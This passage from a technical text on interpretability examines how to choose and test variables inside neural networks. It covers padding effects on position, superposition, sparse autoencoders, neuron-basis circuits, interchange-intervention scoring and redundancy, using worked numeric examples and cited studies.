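One clearly visible light inside the band scored 7%. Moving the picture up or down made the light detectable again. When Alsallakh and colleagues switched to padding that mirrored the values at the border, the scores became almost the same everywhere. The channels feeding the final layers therefore had different effects inside the band than elsewhere, although every position used the same weights.

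Padding also gives generators information about position. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, filled the input of StyleGAN2's convolutional layers with the same number at every position, so the input carried no information about position. The generated images still had structured borders. A version without padding produced images filled with a single colour or pattern.

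Xu and colleagues explain this with the average activation at each position. Suppose a filter's nine weights are all 0.1 and the average input is 2. In the interior, the average output is 9 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.8. At an edge, three of the weights fall on zero padding and the average is 1.2, and in a corner it is 0.8. The average activation therefore indicates position clearly near the borders but only vaguely in the centre, where many positions have similar averages.

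They found that DCGAN and Progressive GAN also rely on padding, even though these generators also get position information from their fully connected first layer, which has separate weights for every position on the initial grid. StyleGAN2 normally starts from a 4×4 grid of learned vectors, so its positions also start out different. Borders make up a large part of the small maps in a generator's early layers. In an 8×8 map, like those in layer4 of the church generator, 28 of the 64 neurons touch the border.

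In *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence in the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 2.1. They trained a linear layer to predict positions from the network's last activations. The layer's error was 0.006 with zero padding and 0.033 with circular padding, which continues each edge with values from the opposite edge. For random features, the error was 0.077.

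They also inserted strips of zeros in the middle of the maps. The picture split along the strips, with sky on one side and land or sea on the other, so the padding affects what the model draws and not just how it finishes the edges. Switching to another type of padding is a less conclusive test, because the model never saw it in training. *StyleID++* (2026) uses circular padding to weaken the position signal in a diffusion model, but notes that the activations still depend on position.

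*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) suggests a way to divide the positions. In its mathematical model, zero padding lets the network distinguish patches in the interior, at an edge and in a corner. Each patch then draws only on training patches that overlap the border in the same way.

### Testing a channel region by region

*Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023) compares each channel's activations in the top row, bottom row, left column and right column with its activations in the rest of the map. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 80% of the activations in the top row are below 1 but only 30% of those in the rest of the map are, the gap at 1 is 0.5. A statistic of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

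In the layers that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues plotted, the average was between 0.1 and 0.3, so most channels behave similarly at the border and in the centre. An ordinary edge detector can also have a high value, because padding looks like an edge. They therefore made a second comparison with only the most extreme central activations, which are likely to come from real edges. About 2% of the filters in three classifiers exceeded 0.5 in both comparisons. ResNet-50 had 81 such filters, or 193 with a cutoff of 0.4.

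In the examples examined, replacing the padding zeros with a mirror image of the map's own values removed the difference. The test is worse at finding channels that receive position information from earlier layers. One such channel marked the second row from the top, where its own filter doesn't touch the padding.

These results make a whole map a reasonable default, but they only compare how active a channel is. Someone who wants to use the map as a causal variable should also compare its effects. In a generator, this could work as follows:

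1. Average the channel's map over many latent vectors and look for lines or bands that don't match anything in the pictures.
2. Take a small pattern that the channel often produces, write it into the map at one position, and measure the change in the matching patch of the image.
3. Repeat this at other positions and for other latent vectors, and average the changes for each region.

The regions being compared need to have similar contents. The top of a church picture is usually sky, and the door channels in the section on measuring channels had little effect there because of the surroundings, not the border. A fair comparison would use patches of wall near the border and in the centre. If the pattern changes wall patches by about 20 brightness levels everywhere except the top row, where it changes them by 4, the analyst should treat the top row as a separate variable.

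Splitting a 16×16 map into its border and its interior gives one variable with 60 neurons and another with 196. Doing this for all 512 channels gives 1,024 variables, compared with 131,072 if each neuron is its own variable. But copying only one region from another image can create a mismatch where the regions meet, like the one between the neighbouring neurons P and Q in the section on interventions, so the analyst should split only the channels that fail the test.

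### Deciding whether a channel mixes concepts

A channel that responds to dogs and cats may be responding to a single concept, pets, even if it looks polysemantic. Oikarinen and colleagues use this example to compare ways of scoring explanations. Such a channel might be active for two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, and inactive for pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Explanation | Share of active pictures it fits | IoU |
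|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

An analyst who looks only at the pictures that activate the channel can't rule out "animal", because the evidence against it is in the pictures that don't activate it. If "pet" isn't in the list of labels, the analyst might conclude that the channel mixes two concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by removing correct labels or adding wrong ones, and only five, including IoU and correlation, reliably went down in both cases.

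A channel may also respond to one thing when it is strongly active and to another when it is weakly active. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) therefore looks for explanations over a wider range of activations. It warns that considering only activations above a high threshold can make a layer look uninterpretable when its lower activations have a clear meaning, or interpretable when they don't.

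### Splitting a channel by what feeds it

If a channel does respond to unrelated things, different channels in the previous layer may be responsible. Suppose its activation is

- V := max(0, wheel + metal + fur + ear − 1)

where each word stands for the contribution of one earlier channel. A picture of a car gives contributions of 4, 2, 0 and 0, and a picture of a dog gives 0, 0, 3 and 3. V is 5 in both cases, but the lists of contributions are very different. An analyst can collect such lists for many pictures, cluster them, and divide the channel into one part for each cluster:

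- V₁ := max(0, wheel + metal − 1)
- V₂ := max(0, fur + ear − 1)

For the car, V₁ is 5 and V₂ is 0, and for the dog, V₁ is 0 and V₂ is 5. If both contribute at the same position, the original channel gives 12 − 1 = 11, but the two parts add up to 10 because each subtracts the 1. The split is therefore exact only when one cause is present at a time.

This method divides a channel by its causes, but the two parts have the same effects. The next layer multiplies a 5 from V by the same weights whether wheels or fur caused it, so swapping one for the other changes nothing. If the network treats cars and dogs differently, it must be using other channels to do so. The split can explain why the channel was active in a particular picture, but to find a variable that affects only dogs, the analyst has to look at several channels together.

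### Three concepts in two channels

Networks can represent more concepts than they have channels by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition. Suppose two channels represent brick, foliage and sky with three directions spaced 120 degrees apart:

- brick: (1, 0)
- foliage: (−0.5, 0.87)
- sky: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is the value of channel 1 and the second is the value of channel 2. Both are taken before the nonlinear function, so they can be negative. If several concepts are present, their vectors add up. To read a concept, the next layer multiplies each channel value by the matching number in the concept's direction and adds the products.

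| Present | Channels 1 and 2 | Brick reading | Foliage reading | Sky reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| foliage | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| sky | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| brick and foliage | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one concept is present, replacing negative readings with zero gives the right answer. With two concepts, both readings are half as strong as they should be, and with all three, the concepts cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works well only when few of the concepts occur together at the same position.

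Neither channel is a good variable. Zeroing channel 1 removes brick completely, but it also lowers the reading for foliage or sky from 1 to 0.75 when that concept is present alone. An analyst would find that the channel affects all three concepts and might not realize that each has its own direction. The directions aren't fully separate variables either, because adding 1 unit of brick lowers the readings for foliage and sky by 0.5 each.

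### Comparing channels with other axes

The simplest methods for finding directions are older than neural networks. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary the most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the activations are statistically independent of each other, and these don't have to be at right angles.

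Dey, Taylor and colleagues applied both to the first two layers of the classifier InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020). They ran a million photographs through the network and took one position vector from each, at a random position away from the border. They then generated images for points along each direction to see which visual property changed.

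The researchers expected to find seven properties, based on earlier studies of single channels, including the angle and spacing of stripes and contrasts such as green against red. With 16 directions, ICA found all seven in both layers, while PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second. The researchers judged by eye which property each series of images showed, and they acknowledge that knowing what to look for could have influenced them. In a separate test on artificial filters with three known properties, ICA found all three, PCA found two and non-negative matrix factorization found none.

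In the final version, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues add a direct comparison of directions with channels for another classifier, AlexNet. They report that 42 principal components account for 80% of the variation in its first fully connected layer, while it takes 2,782 neurons to account for the same share. But PCA is designed to capture as much variation as possible in the first few directions, so it would need fewer components than neurons in almost any network.

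Two other tests are more informative. In most layers, removing the highest-variance principal components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. Dey and colleagues also showed 22 people two series of images, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and asked which changed smoothly. In every layer, the participants did better on average with principal components than with neurons. So the network seems to depend on combinations of channels that people can recognize, but a principal component can still mix several concepts that often occur together.

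### Sparse autoencoders on convolutional layers

PCA can't find more directions than there are channels, so it can't undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder can, because it learns more directions than the layer has channels and uses only a few of them at a time. For a position vector x, a simple version computes

- features := max(0, W₁x + b₁)
- reconstruction := W₂ × features + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make the reconstruction close to x while keeping most features at zero. In the brick example, an autoencoder could have the three directions in both W₁ and W₂, and constants of zero. It would then turn (1, 0) into a brick feature of 1 and reconstruct the vector exactly. For brick and foliage together, it would compute brick and foliage features of 0.5 each and reconstruct (0.25, 0.43), which is half the original vector.

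The vector of channel activations at each position usually counts as a separate sample, so a layer with 512 channels and 16×16 positions yields 256 samples per image. An autoencoder with eight times as many features as channels replaces the 512 activation maps with 4,096 feature maps, most of them nearly empty. It changes the channel axes but not the positions, so an analyst still has to decide whether the variable is a feature at one position or the feature's entire map. The region-by-region test applies to feature maps too. Leaving border positions out of the samples, as Dey and colleagues did for PCA and ICA, may produce directions that don't fit the borders.

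*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons in the classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16 with directions learned by sparse autoencoders or non-negative matrix factorization. In three online experiments, 481 people had to recognize what the images that most strongly activated a neuron or direction had in common, and pick out new images with the same pattern.

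The learned directions were easier to recognize in all three experiments, and their advantage grew with depth. ResNet50 scored as more interpretable than VGG16 only when Colin and colleagues used the learned directions. Its concepts may be spread over more channels, which would make it look worse when people judge single neurons. Since the task uses only the most strongly activating images, it doesn't show what the directions mean at lower activations or what happens when an analyst changes them.

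In a generator, the change in the image matters most. An analyst can train the autoencoder on position vectors from many latent inputs, increase one feature over a region, and run the remaining layers. The best way to increase the feature is to add the change in the reconstruction to the original activations, because replacing the activations with the reconstruction would also change everything the autoencoder missed. In a diffusion model, the samples also come from different denoising steps, and a feature's effect may differ between them.

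### Language-model circuits in the neuron basis

Much of the case for sparse autoencoders depends on the idea that neurons are too mixed to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" instead of "is". For several types of variable, they ranked the variables by their estimated effects, kept the highest-ranked ones as a circuit, and set the rest to their means. If a circuit is good, the model still prefers "are" when only the circuit is kept, and loses that preference when the circuit is removed.

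About 200 of the 458,752 neurons per token in the model's fully connected layers were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, as few as with sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier findings to two choices.

They read the neurons directly after the nonlinear function. Earlier comparisons used the output of the whole fully connected part, after another matrix has mixed the neurons. Circuits made from the entries of that output were about 100 times larger. They also used a better method for estimating effects, which replaces each nonlinear step with a straight line that fits the current input. With integrated gradients, circuits made from autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller than circuits made from neurons.

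A second experiment used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The researchers found 257 neurons with large estimated effects, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group didn't alter the top answer. For most of the 50 questions of this kind, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

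A neuron in a small circuit can have more than one meaning, for example if it is essential for verb agreement but also responds to something unrelated in other texts. Arora and colleagues note that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their result is compatible with the experiments with people, because it measures how many variables it takes to reproduce a behaviour, not how easily someone can recognize what each one represents. For an image generator, an analyst would have to run a similar comparison between channels and learned directions, using a behaviour such as the amount of foliage.

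### Why the nonlinear function can favour neurons

Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do well as variables because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Suppose two neurons have values (3, 4), and the next layer multiplies them by weights (1, 2) and adds the products, which gives 3 + 8 = 11. If we rotate both the values and the weights by 90 degrees, the values become (−4, 3) and the weights (−2, 1), which again gives 8 + 3 = 11. A purely linear network works equally well with any axes, so there is no reason for its concepts to line up with the neurons.

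The rotation changes the result if a function that replaces negative numbers with zero comes before the weights. The original values stay at (3, 4) and give 11, but the rotated values become (0, 3) and give 3. The neuron axes now differ from other directions, and researchers call them a privileged basis. The function can switch off a concept that lines up with one axis without affecting the others, which makes training more likely to align concepts with the axes.

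The same argument applies to channels in a convolutional layer, as long as the analyst reads them after the nonlinear function. It suggests that training favors channels that each represent one concept, but it does not guarantee this outcome. If there are more useful concepts than channels, the network may gain more by representing the concepts in superposition than it loses from interference between them.

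### What learned directions cost

An autoencoder for 512 channels with 4,096 features has 2 × 512 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 weights, excluding biases, compared with 2,359,296 in the 3×3 convolutional layer that produces the channels. The analyst has to train an autoencoder for every layer of interest, and possibly retrain it when the generator changes, whereas using the channels directly requires no additional training.

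The reconstruction is also never perfect, so a causal model built from the features needs an extra variable for the error, which has no clear meaning. If the error contains something the later layers use, leaving it out changes the image. Grant and colleagues found that in language models, just replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction moves the network away from its natural states.

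The features depend on choices the analyst makes in training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, list several known problems:

- Some features are dead, meaning that they are never active.
- A feature can split. A small autoencoder might have one feature for dogs, and a larger one might have a separate feature for each breed.
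- One feature can absorb part of another. A "dog" feature might stay silent for poodles because a "poodle" feature already covers them.
- Training again from a different random start can produce different features.

Absorption is especially problematic in a causal model. If an analyst sets the dog feature to zero and a poodle still appears, that feature might seem unnecessary for drawing dogs. Repeating the intervention with an autoencoder of a different size or random initialization would show whether the conclusion depends on these choices. Channels are also arbitrary, in that another training run of the generator would give different ones, but they are actual parts of the network under study.

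### Features that need several numbers

Some properties don't fit on a single direction, whether it comes from a channel or an autoencoder. The direction a curve faces is an angle, and an angle of 359 degrees is almost the same as one of 1 degree. A network can represent it with two numbers that lie on a circle:

| Angle | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 |
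| 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | −1 |

A network can represent an angle with two numbers, its cosine and sine. Setting the cosine to 0 doesn't determine the angle, which could be 90 or 270 degrees. Setting both numbers to their average over all angles gives (0, 0), which doesn't correspond to any angle. It is therefore more natural to treat the pair as one variable, and an intervention should move it from one point on the circle to another. A sparse autoencoder may instead use a separate feature for each range of angles, and the analyst then has to notice that these features together represent one variable.

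Combinations of properties create a different problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that adding up one vector per word gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same representation. They propose that networks combine each word, or filler, with a vector for its role in the sentence:

representation = W × (sum over all pairs of filler ⊗ role) + b

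The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "subject" is (3, 1), their product has the four entries 3, 1, 6 and 2. Combining "cats" with the role "object" gives different entries, so the order is preserved. The matrix W and the constant b then turn the sum into the vector the network uses.

McCoy and colleagues replaced the representations in several networks, including seven large language models, with vectors computed from this formula, and the networks behaved largely the same. They also edited a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for combinations that weren't in the data used to fit it, such as "scientist" as a subject, which suggests that the networks build the combinations from reusable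 parts. A separate direction for every combination could in principle explain the first two results, but the networks would need a huge number of them.

A convolutional layer can keep some combinations apart more simply, by their positions. If a red door and a blue window are at different positions, "red" and "door" are active in one position vector and "blue" and "window" in another. Averaging the maps over all positions loses these pairings, so the result is the same as for a blue door and a red window. When two objects share a position vector, as they often do in an 8×8 map, the network needs another way to record which colour belongs to which object.

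### Attention heads as vector-valued variables

In a transformer, the closest counterpart to an activation map is the output of an attention head. Oikarinen and colleagues exclude heads from their framework because it covers only units with a single number. In GPT-2 small, a head handles 64 numbers for every token. For each token, it computes a weight for every token it can read from and uses the weights to average their value vectors:

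head output = sum over tokens of (attention weight × value vector)

If two tokens have value vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) and an attention head gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the head's output is (3, 1). This output depends on both the information in the value vectors and how much the head takes from each token, which the weights determine. An analyst can treat the output as one variable or intervene on the value vectors and the weights separately. Setting both weights to 0.5 while keeping the value vectors fixed gives (2, 2), which tests whether it matters that the head reads mostly from the first token.

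A head uses the same weights at every position, as a channel does. But the entries of its output at one token are different measurements at the same position, so they resemble a group of channels in a position vector more than an activation map.

There is also less reason to split a head into its individual entries. No nonlinear function acts on them separately between the value vectors and the head's output weights, so rotating the entries, as in the example with (3, 4), and adjusting the weights to match would give exactly the same result. The boundary between heads is less arbitrary because each head computes its own attention weights, so mixing the entries of two heads would mix information read from different tokens.

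A head can still have several functions, just as a channel can respond to several concepts. To separate these functions, an analyst can look for directions within the head's 64 dimensions. If a function needs more than one number to represent it, the analyst can treat several directions as one variable.

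## Testing whether the chosen variables are the right ones

Intervening on the parts of a layer gives some results even when the layer is divided badly, so the analyst needs experiments that could show that the division doesn't fit the network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers often skip this step. When a method gives promising results for neurons, for example, they assume that the network also organizes the behaviour at the level of neurons. Hu and colleagues propose treating the level of analysis as a hypothesis and looking for evidence at adjacent levels. Their example comes from the brain's prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still read task variables from a population of neurons after leaving out the individually selective ones.

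### A procedure for comparing partitions

Suppose an analyst has sorted the 512 channels of the example layer into 16 groups of 32, and thinks that one group produces the trees in generated churches. A test could go like this:

1. Choose a measure of the behaviour, such as the number of tree pixels, and set aside some latent vectors that play no part in forming the groups.
2. Intervene on the tree group and on many random sets of 32 channels, and compare the effects.
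3. Repeat the comparison on the latent vectors set aside, and with another way of choosing the new values.
4. Form the groups again from other samples of images, and see whether the same channels end up together.
5. Produce the same coarse value, such as "trees on", with different activations, and see whether the effect stays the same.
6. Intervene on the other 480 channels, and see whether they can also add or remove trees.
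7. Do the same for a finer partition, such as 32 groups of 16, and a coarser one, such as 8 groups of 64.

For the last step, it helps to calculate how much two sets of channels depend on each other:

interaction = effect of changing both − effect of changing the first − effect of changing the second

Suppose zeroing either half of the tree group alone removes 50 tree pixels, but zeroing both halves removes 600. The interaction is 600 − (50 + 50) = 500, so the halves can largely replace each other and the analyst should keep them together. If the halves remove 350 and 250 pixels separately and 600 together, the interaction is 0. The finer partition predicts the joint effect just as well, and it may reveal more, for example if one half draws trunks and the other draws leaves. The same calculation for two whole groups shows whether to merge them.

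If several partitions pass, the coarsest one gives the simplest model, but it still has to separate the things the analyst is asking about. A single group containing the whole layer passes step 6 automatically, because no other channels are left to test.

### Random sets and stronger controls

The tree group has a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than all of 19 random sets by luck. That chance is too high for an analyst who tests 16 groups, because on average 0.8 of them would pass by luck. With 999 random sets, the expected number falls to 0.016. Testing 999 sets on 100 images takes about 17 minutes at 100 runs per second, and the same random sets work for all 16 groups.

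The random sets need to be the same size as the group, because large sets tend to have large effects whatever they contain. Chouman and colleagues show this with attention heads in GPT-2, using a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. They restored heads' normal outputs in a disrupted run and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name came back. Seven heads known from earlier research restored 12%, while 30 heads chosen by their own method restored 41%. But 30 random heads restored 23%, so part of the advantage over the seven known heads comes from size alone. They also tested which kinds of stored information picked out causally important heads, but no result was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

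The Manifestation Unit Protocol of July 2026 keeps a record of each component's name, the concepts it responds to, related components, activity statistics and suggested interventions. Software then retrieves the components that match a question. In the image classifier described earlier, the controls had a matched budget, meaning the same number of filters and the same amplification.

| How Chouman and colleagues chose eight filters | Trials in which the prediction switched to the target class |
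|---|---|
| At random | 6.7% |
| By selectivity for the target class | 58.9% |
| By selectivity, using only filters whose strongest class is the target | 76.3% |

Most of the improvement over random filters comes from choosing selective filters, and the extra rule adds 17.4 points. For the tree group, a similar control would be the 32 channels whose maps match trees best. If these have as much effect as the group, the clustering has added little.

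Chouman and colleagues also searched for better amplification factors for the class pairs that had not switched, which raised the number that switched to 88 of 90. They kept 76.3% as their main result. An analyst who tunes an intervention for the chosen channels this way should tune it equally for the random sets.

### New images and resampled groups

An analyst who tries a thousand sets of channels and keeps the best one will usually overestimate its effect, because its high score is partly due to luck. Measuring the effect again on new latent vectors corrects the overestimate. If the claim covers churches in general, the new images should also include kinds of church that were rare in the first sample.

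The analyst can also change how the new values are chosen, to test whether the effect depends on that choice. Suppose zeroing the tree group removes the trees, but replacing its maps with the same group's maps from images of treeless churches doesn't. The all-zero maps may have put later layers in an unnatural state, or the copied maps may not fit the rest of the layer. The analyst can try replacing the maps with their means, and copying maps from treeless churches that otherwise look similar. Until the results agree, the analyst can claim only that zeroing the group removes the trees.

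To check whether the groups are stable, the analyst can form them from two separate samples of images and count how many channels get the same label both times. Besserve and colleagues did a similar test on face generators. The agreement has to be higher than expected by chance, and chance agreement can be high when groups differ in size. If one group contains 90% of the channels and the other 10%, two random assignments with these proportions agree on average on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of channels.

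Another test is to train the network again. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders can learn different individual features while the subspaces the features occupy remain similar. Then the subspace is a better candidate for the variable than any one feature.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves a related result for blocks of learned coordinates, where each block represents one concept. Any reversible change of coordinates within the blocks preserves every exact causal model built on them, provided the analyst updates the interventions to match. A change that mixes blocks does not preserve at least one such model.

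Suppose A and B are separate yes-or-no variables, and a new representation stores B and whether A and B differ. Setting A to 0 in the old representation is equivalent to copying the current value of B into the "differ" variable in the new one, so the intervention no longer sets a variable to a constant.

### One coarse value, several sets of activations

An analyst might treat the tree group as a switch that is either on or off. Many different maps count as "on", so the analyst should copy the group's maps from several pictures with trees, one at a time, into the same treeless picture. If the results have 580, 600 and 615 tree pixels, "on" has a fairly definite effect. If they have 40, 300 and 900, the switch leaves out something important, perhaps the size or position of the trees. The analyst can then add a variable for size, or use the complete maps as the value. Each value then corresponds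 to only one set of activations, so this test no longer applies.

Zaghw and colleagues faced the same choice in a small experiment with artificial data. Each block had two numbers but represented a concept with only one, so many states of the block gave the same concept value. They always chose the state closest to the current one, then transferred the edits to four separately trained networks. The error after an edit was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for plain reconstruction. The conditions were favourable, since the networks' structure matched the data and the researchers had excluded six other networks that reconstructed poorly. The experiment also doesn't show whether other states with the same concept value would have worked as well.

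### Scoring a causal model with interchange interventions

An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it has for another input, as hybridization does with channels. To score a proposed causal model, the analyst makes the same exchange in the model and in the network and checks whether the outputs agree. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, define the score for one variable as

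interchange intervention accuracy = number of exchanges with matching outputs / number of exchanges tested

One of their tasks is adding three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Suppose a small network stores them separately as V₁, V₂ and V₃ and adds them at the end. An analyst proposes this causal model:

- P := X + Y
- Output := P + Z

The analyst doesn't know which part of the network corresponds to P and tries three options. In the first row of the table, P is 5 + 1 = 6 for the source input. The model keeps Z = 4 from the base input, so it predicts 10.

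| Base input | Source input | Prediction | V₁ copied | V₁ and V₂ copied | All three copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 5, 1, 7 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| 1, 6, 2 | 4, 6, 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 7, 2, 5 | 3, 8, 1 | 16 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 9, 4, 6 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| **Accuracy** | | | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The pair has exactly the right granularity. V₁ alone is too fine, and all three variables together are too coarse. The pair also passes the test in the previous section, because P = 6 has the same effect whether it comes from 5 + 1 or 2 + 4.

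The 50% for V₁ depends on the choice of inputs. V₁ gives the right answer only when both inputs have the same Y, which happens in two rows here but would happen in only 10% of random pairs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, therefore asks researchers to state how they sample inputs and interventions. Exchanging each variable with probability 0.5 disturbs the network much more than exchanging each with probability 0.1, and tests a different claim.

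Asiaee also gives margins of error for such scores. If the analyst fixes the number of tests, n, in advance, the 95% margin is at most

margin = √(ln(40) / 2n)

With 1,000 tests, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points, so scores of 91% and 93% would not show which of two partitions is better. A margin of one point requires about 18,400 tests. These margins aren't valid if an analyst keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee provides wider margins that remain valid however often the analyst checks.

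A high score can also be uninformative. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and looked for partial sums in each layer. Up to layer 4, they could locate the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 only the complete sum. In between, several candidate models were partly right. The one with X + Y did better than those with other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y. But a model with a single variable for the complete sum was perfectly accurate in every layer, because that variable only has to pass on the answer. At the other extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, which is true but not very useful.

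Pîslar and colleagues combine several causal models, each used for some inputs, and leave other inputs without any internal explanation. They report the combined model's accuracy and its strength, which is the number of inputs that get an internal explanation. Both numbers are needed because an analyst can raise accuracy by explaining fewer inputs.

Ordinary accuracy can't replace these tests. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines 50 small image networks and finds that accuracy on the usual kind of image can't show which causal model a network uses. The paper also proves that for any causal model chosen from observations alone, however many there are, some network fits all the observations but disagrees with the model on at least 36% of the tested interventions.

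Interchange interventions are limited too, because they use only values that some input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that passing them is equivalent to passing a stricter test of abstraction when that test is restricted to these values. A perfect score therefore doesn't show what happens when a feature map is doubled or set to a value that no input produces.

### The objection from flexible maps

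The score becomes easier to raise when the analyst may transform the activations before exchanging them. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation, which is a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function within a layer. They proved that every network which solves a task then matches every algorithm for that task, under a few further assumptions:

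- There are at most countably many possible inputs.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The assumptions suggest how this can happen. If the activations identify the input, the map can recover the input and calculate the algorithm's intermediate values itself. After an exchange, it can write in whatever activations make the network give the required output. The analyst then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

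Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice, in language models with 31 to 410 million parameters that had to complete sentences with the right name. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched even randomly initialized models, which can't do the task, with close to 100% accuracy. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps worked less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. Flexible maps removed this difference, so an analyst using them could no longer tell which layer held the variable.

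One reply is to allow only simple maps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses linear maps because a successful test shows less when the map is nonlinear. This precaution is sensible, but it assumes that the network represents the variable linearly, and some networks represent information in other ways. Linear maps may also learn part of the task themselves, since Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on it.

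*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but denies that it makes causal abstraction worthless. The paper argues that a network may implement many algorithms in a minimal sense, but a good explanation must also predict what the network does with new inputs. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether both pairs give the same answer. If the child uses this algorithm, it should also work when arrows replace the faces, but a map fitted only to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect that.

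Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Their maps did well on new sentences, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. Testing on new examples of the same kind may therefore not be enough to expose an overly flexible map.

An analyst who exchanges whole channels uses no map, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But the analyst still has flexibility in choosing among 10¹⁵⁴ possible sets of channels, and one of them may fit the first sample of images by luck. This is another reason to hold out some images.

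### Redundancy

In the foliage example from the section on costs, either of two channels could stand in for the other. This redundancy can involve many more parts. Suppose 100 neurons each contribute 0.1 to a signal, and the generator draws a tree whenever the total is above 5. Removing any one neuron lowers the total from 10 to 9.9, so the generator still draws the tree.

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) found this pattern in a 125-million-parameter language model. Some of the model's units compute "A and B" or "A and not B", which makes them easier to interpret. One unit distinguished common function words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas, from content words. Removing its output or reversing its B input changed the prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats.

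Oskin then removed the direction for this distinction from the layer's entire output, which removes the shared signal from all units at once. For example, if four neurons have values 1.1, 0.9, 1 and 1, removing the direction in which all four rise together leaves 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0. In the language model, removing the shared direction increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a direction related to sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

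These ratios probably overstate the importance of the directions. A random direction in a layer with 768 dimensions usually accounts for little of the activity, so removing it does little damage. A fairer control would be a direction along which activations vary as much as they do along the tested ones. Still, the results show why Oskin recommends removing directions instead of units in a redundant network.

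Oskin also found redundancy between layers. Removing the logical units from any one of the deeper layers did little harm. The increases in loss from removing them one layer at a time added up to about 3.5 nats, but removing them from every layer together raised the loss by 5.16 nats. At the end of training, however, removing the same number of random ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the damage had little to do with the units being logical.

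To look for redundancy in the church generator, the analyst can copy the tree group from another image and, in a separate test, copy the rest of the layer instead. If copying the group changes the trees in 90% of pairs and copying the rest changes them in 5%, the group carries most of the information about the trees. If each changes them in about half of the pairs, the group is probably incomplete.

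Another approach is to train a classifier to predict trees from the remaining channels, but the generator may not use the information the classifier finds, as with the position information in the previous section. Hu and colleagues describe a parallel in human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of them predict how people categorize it.

### Compensation

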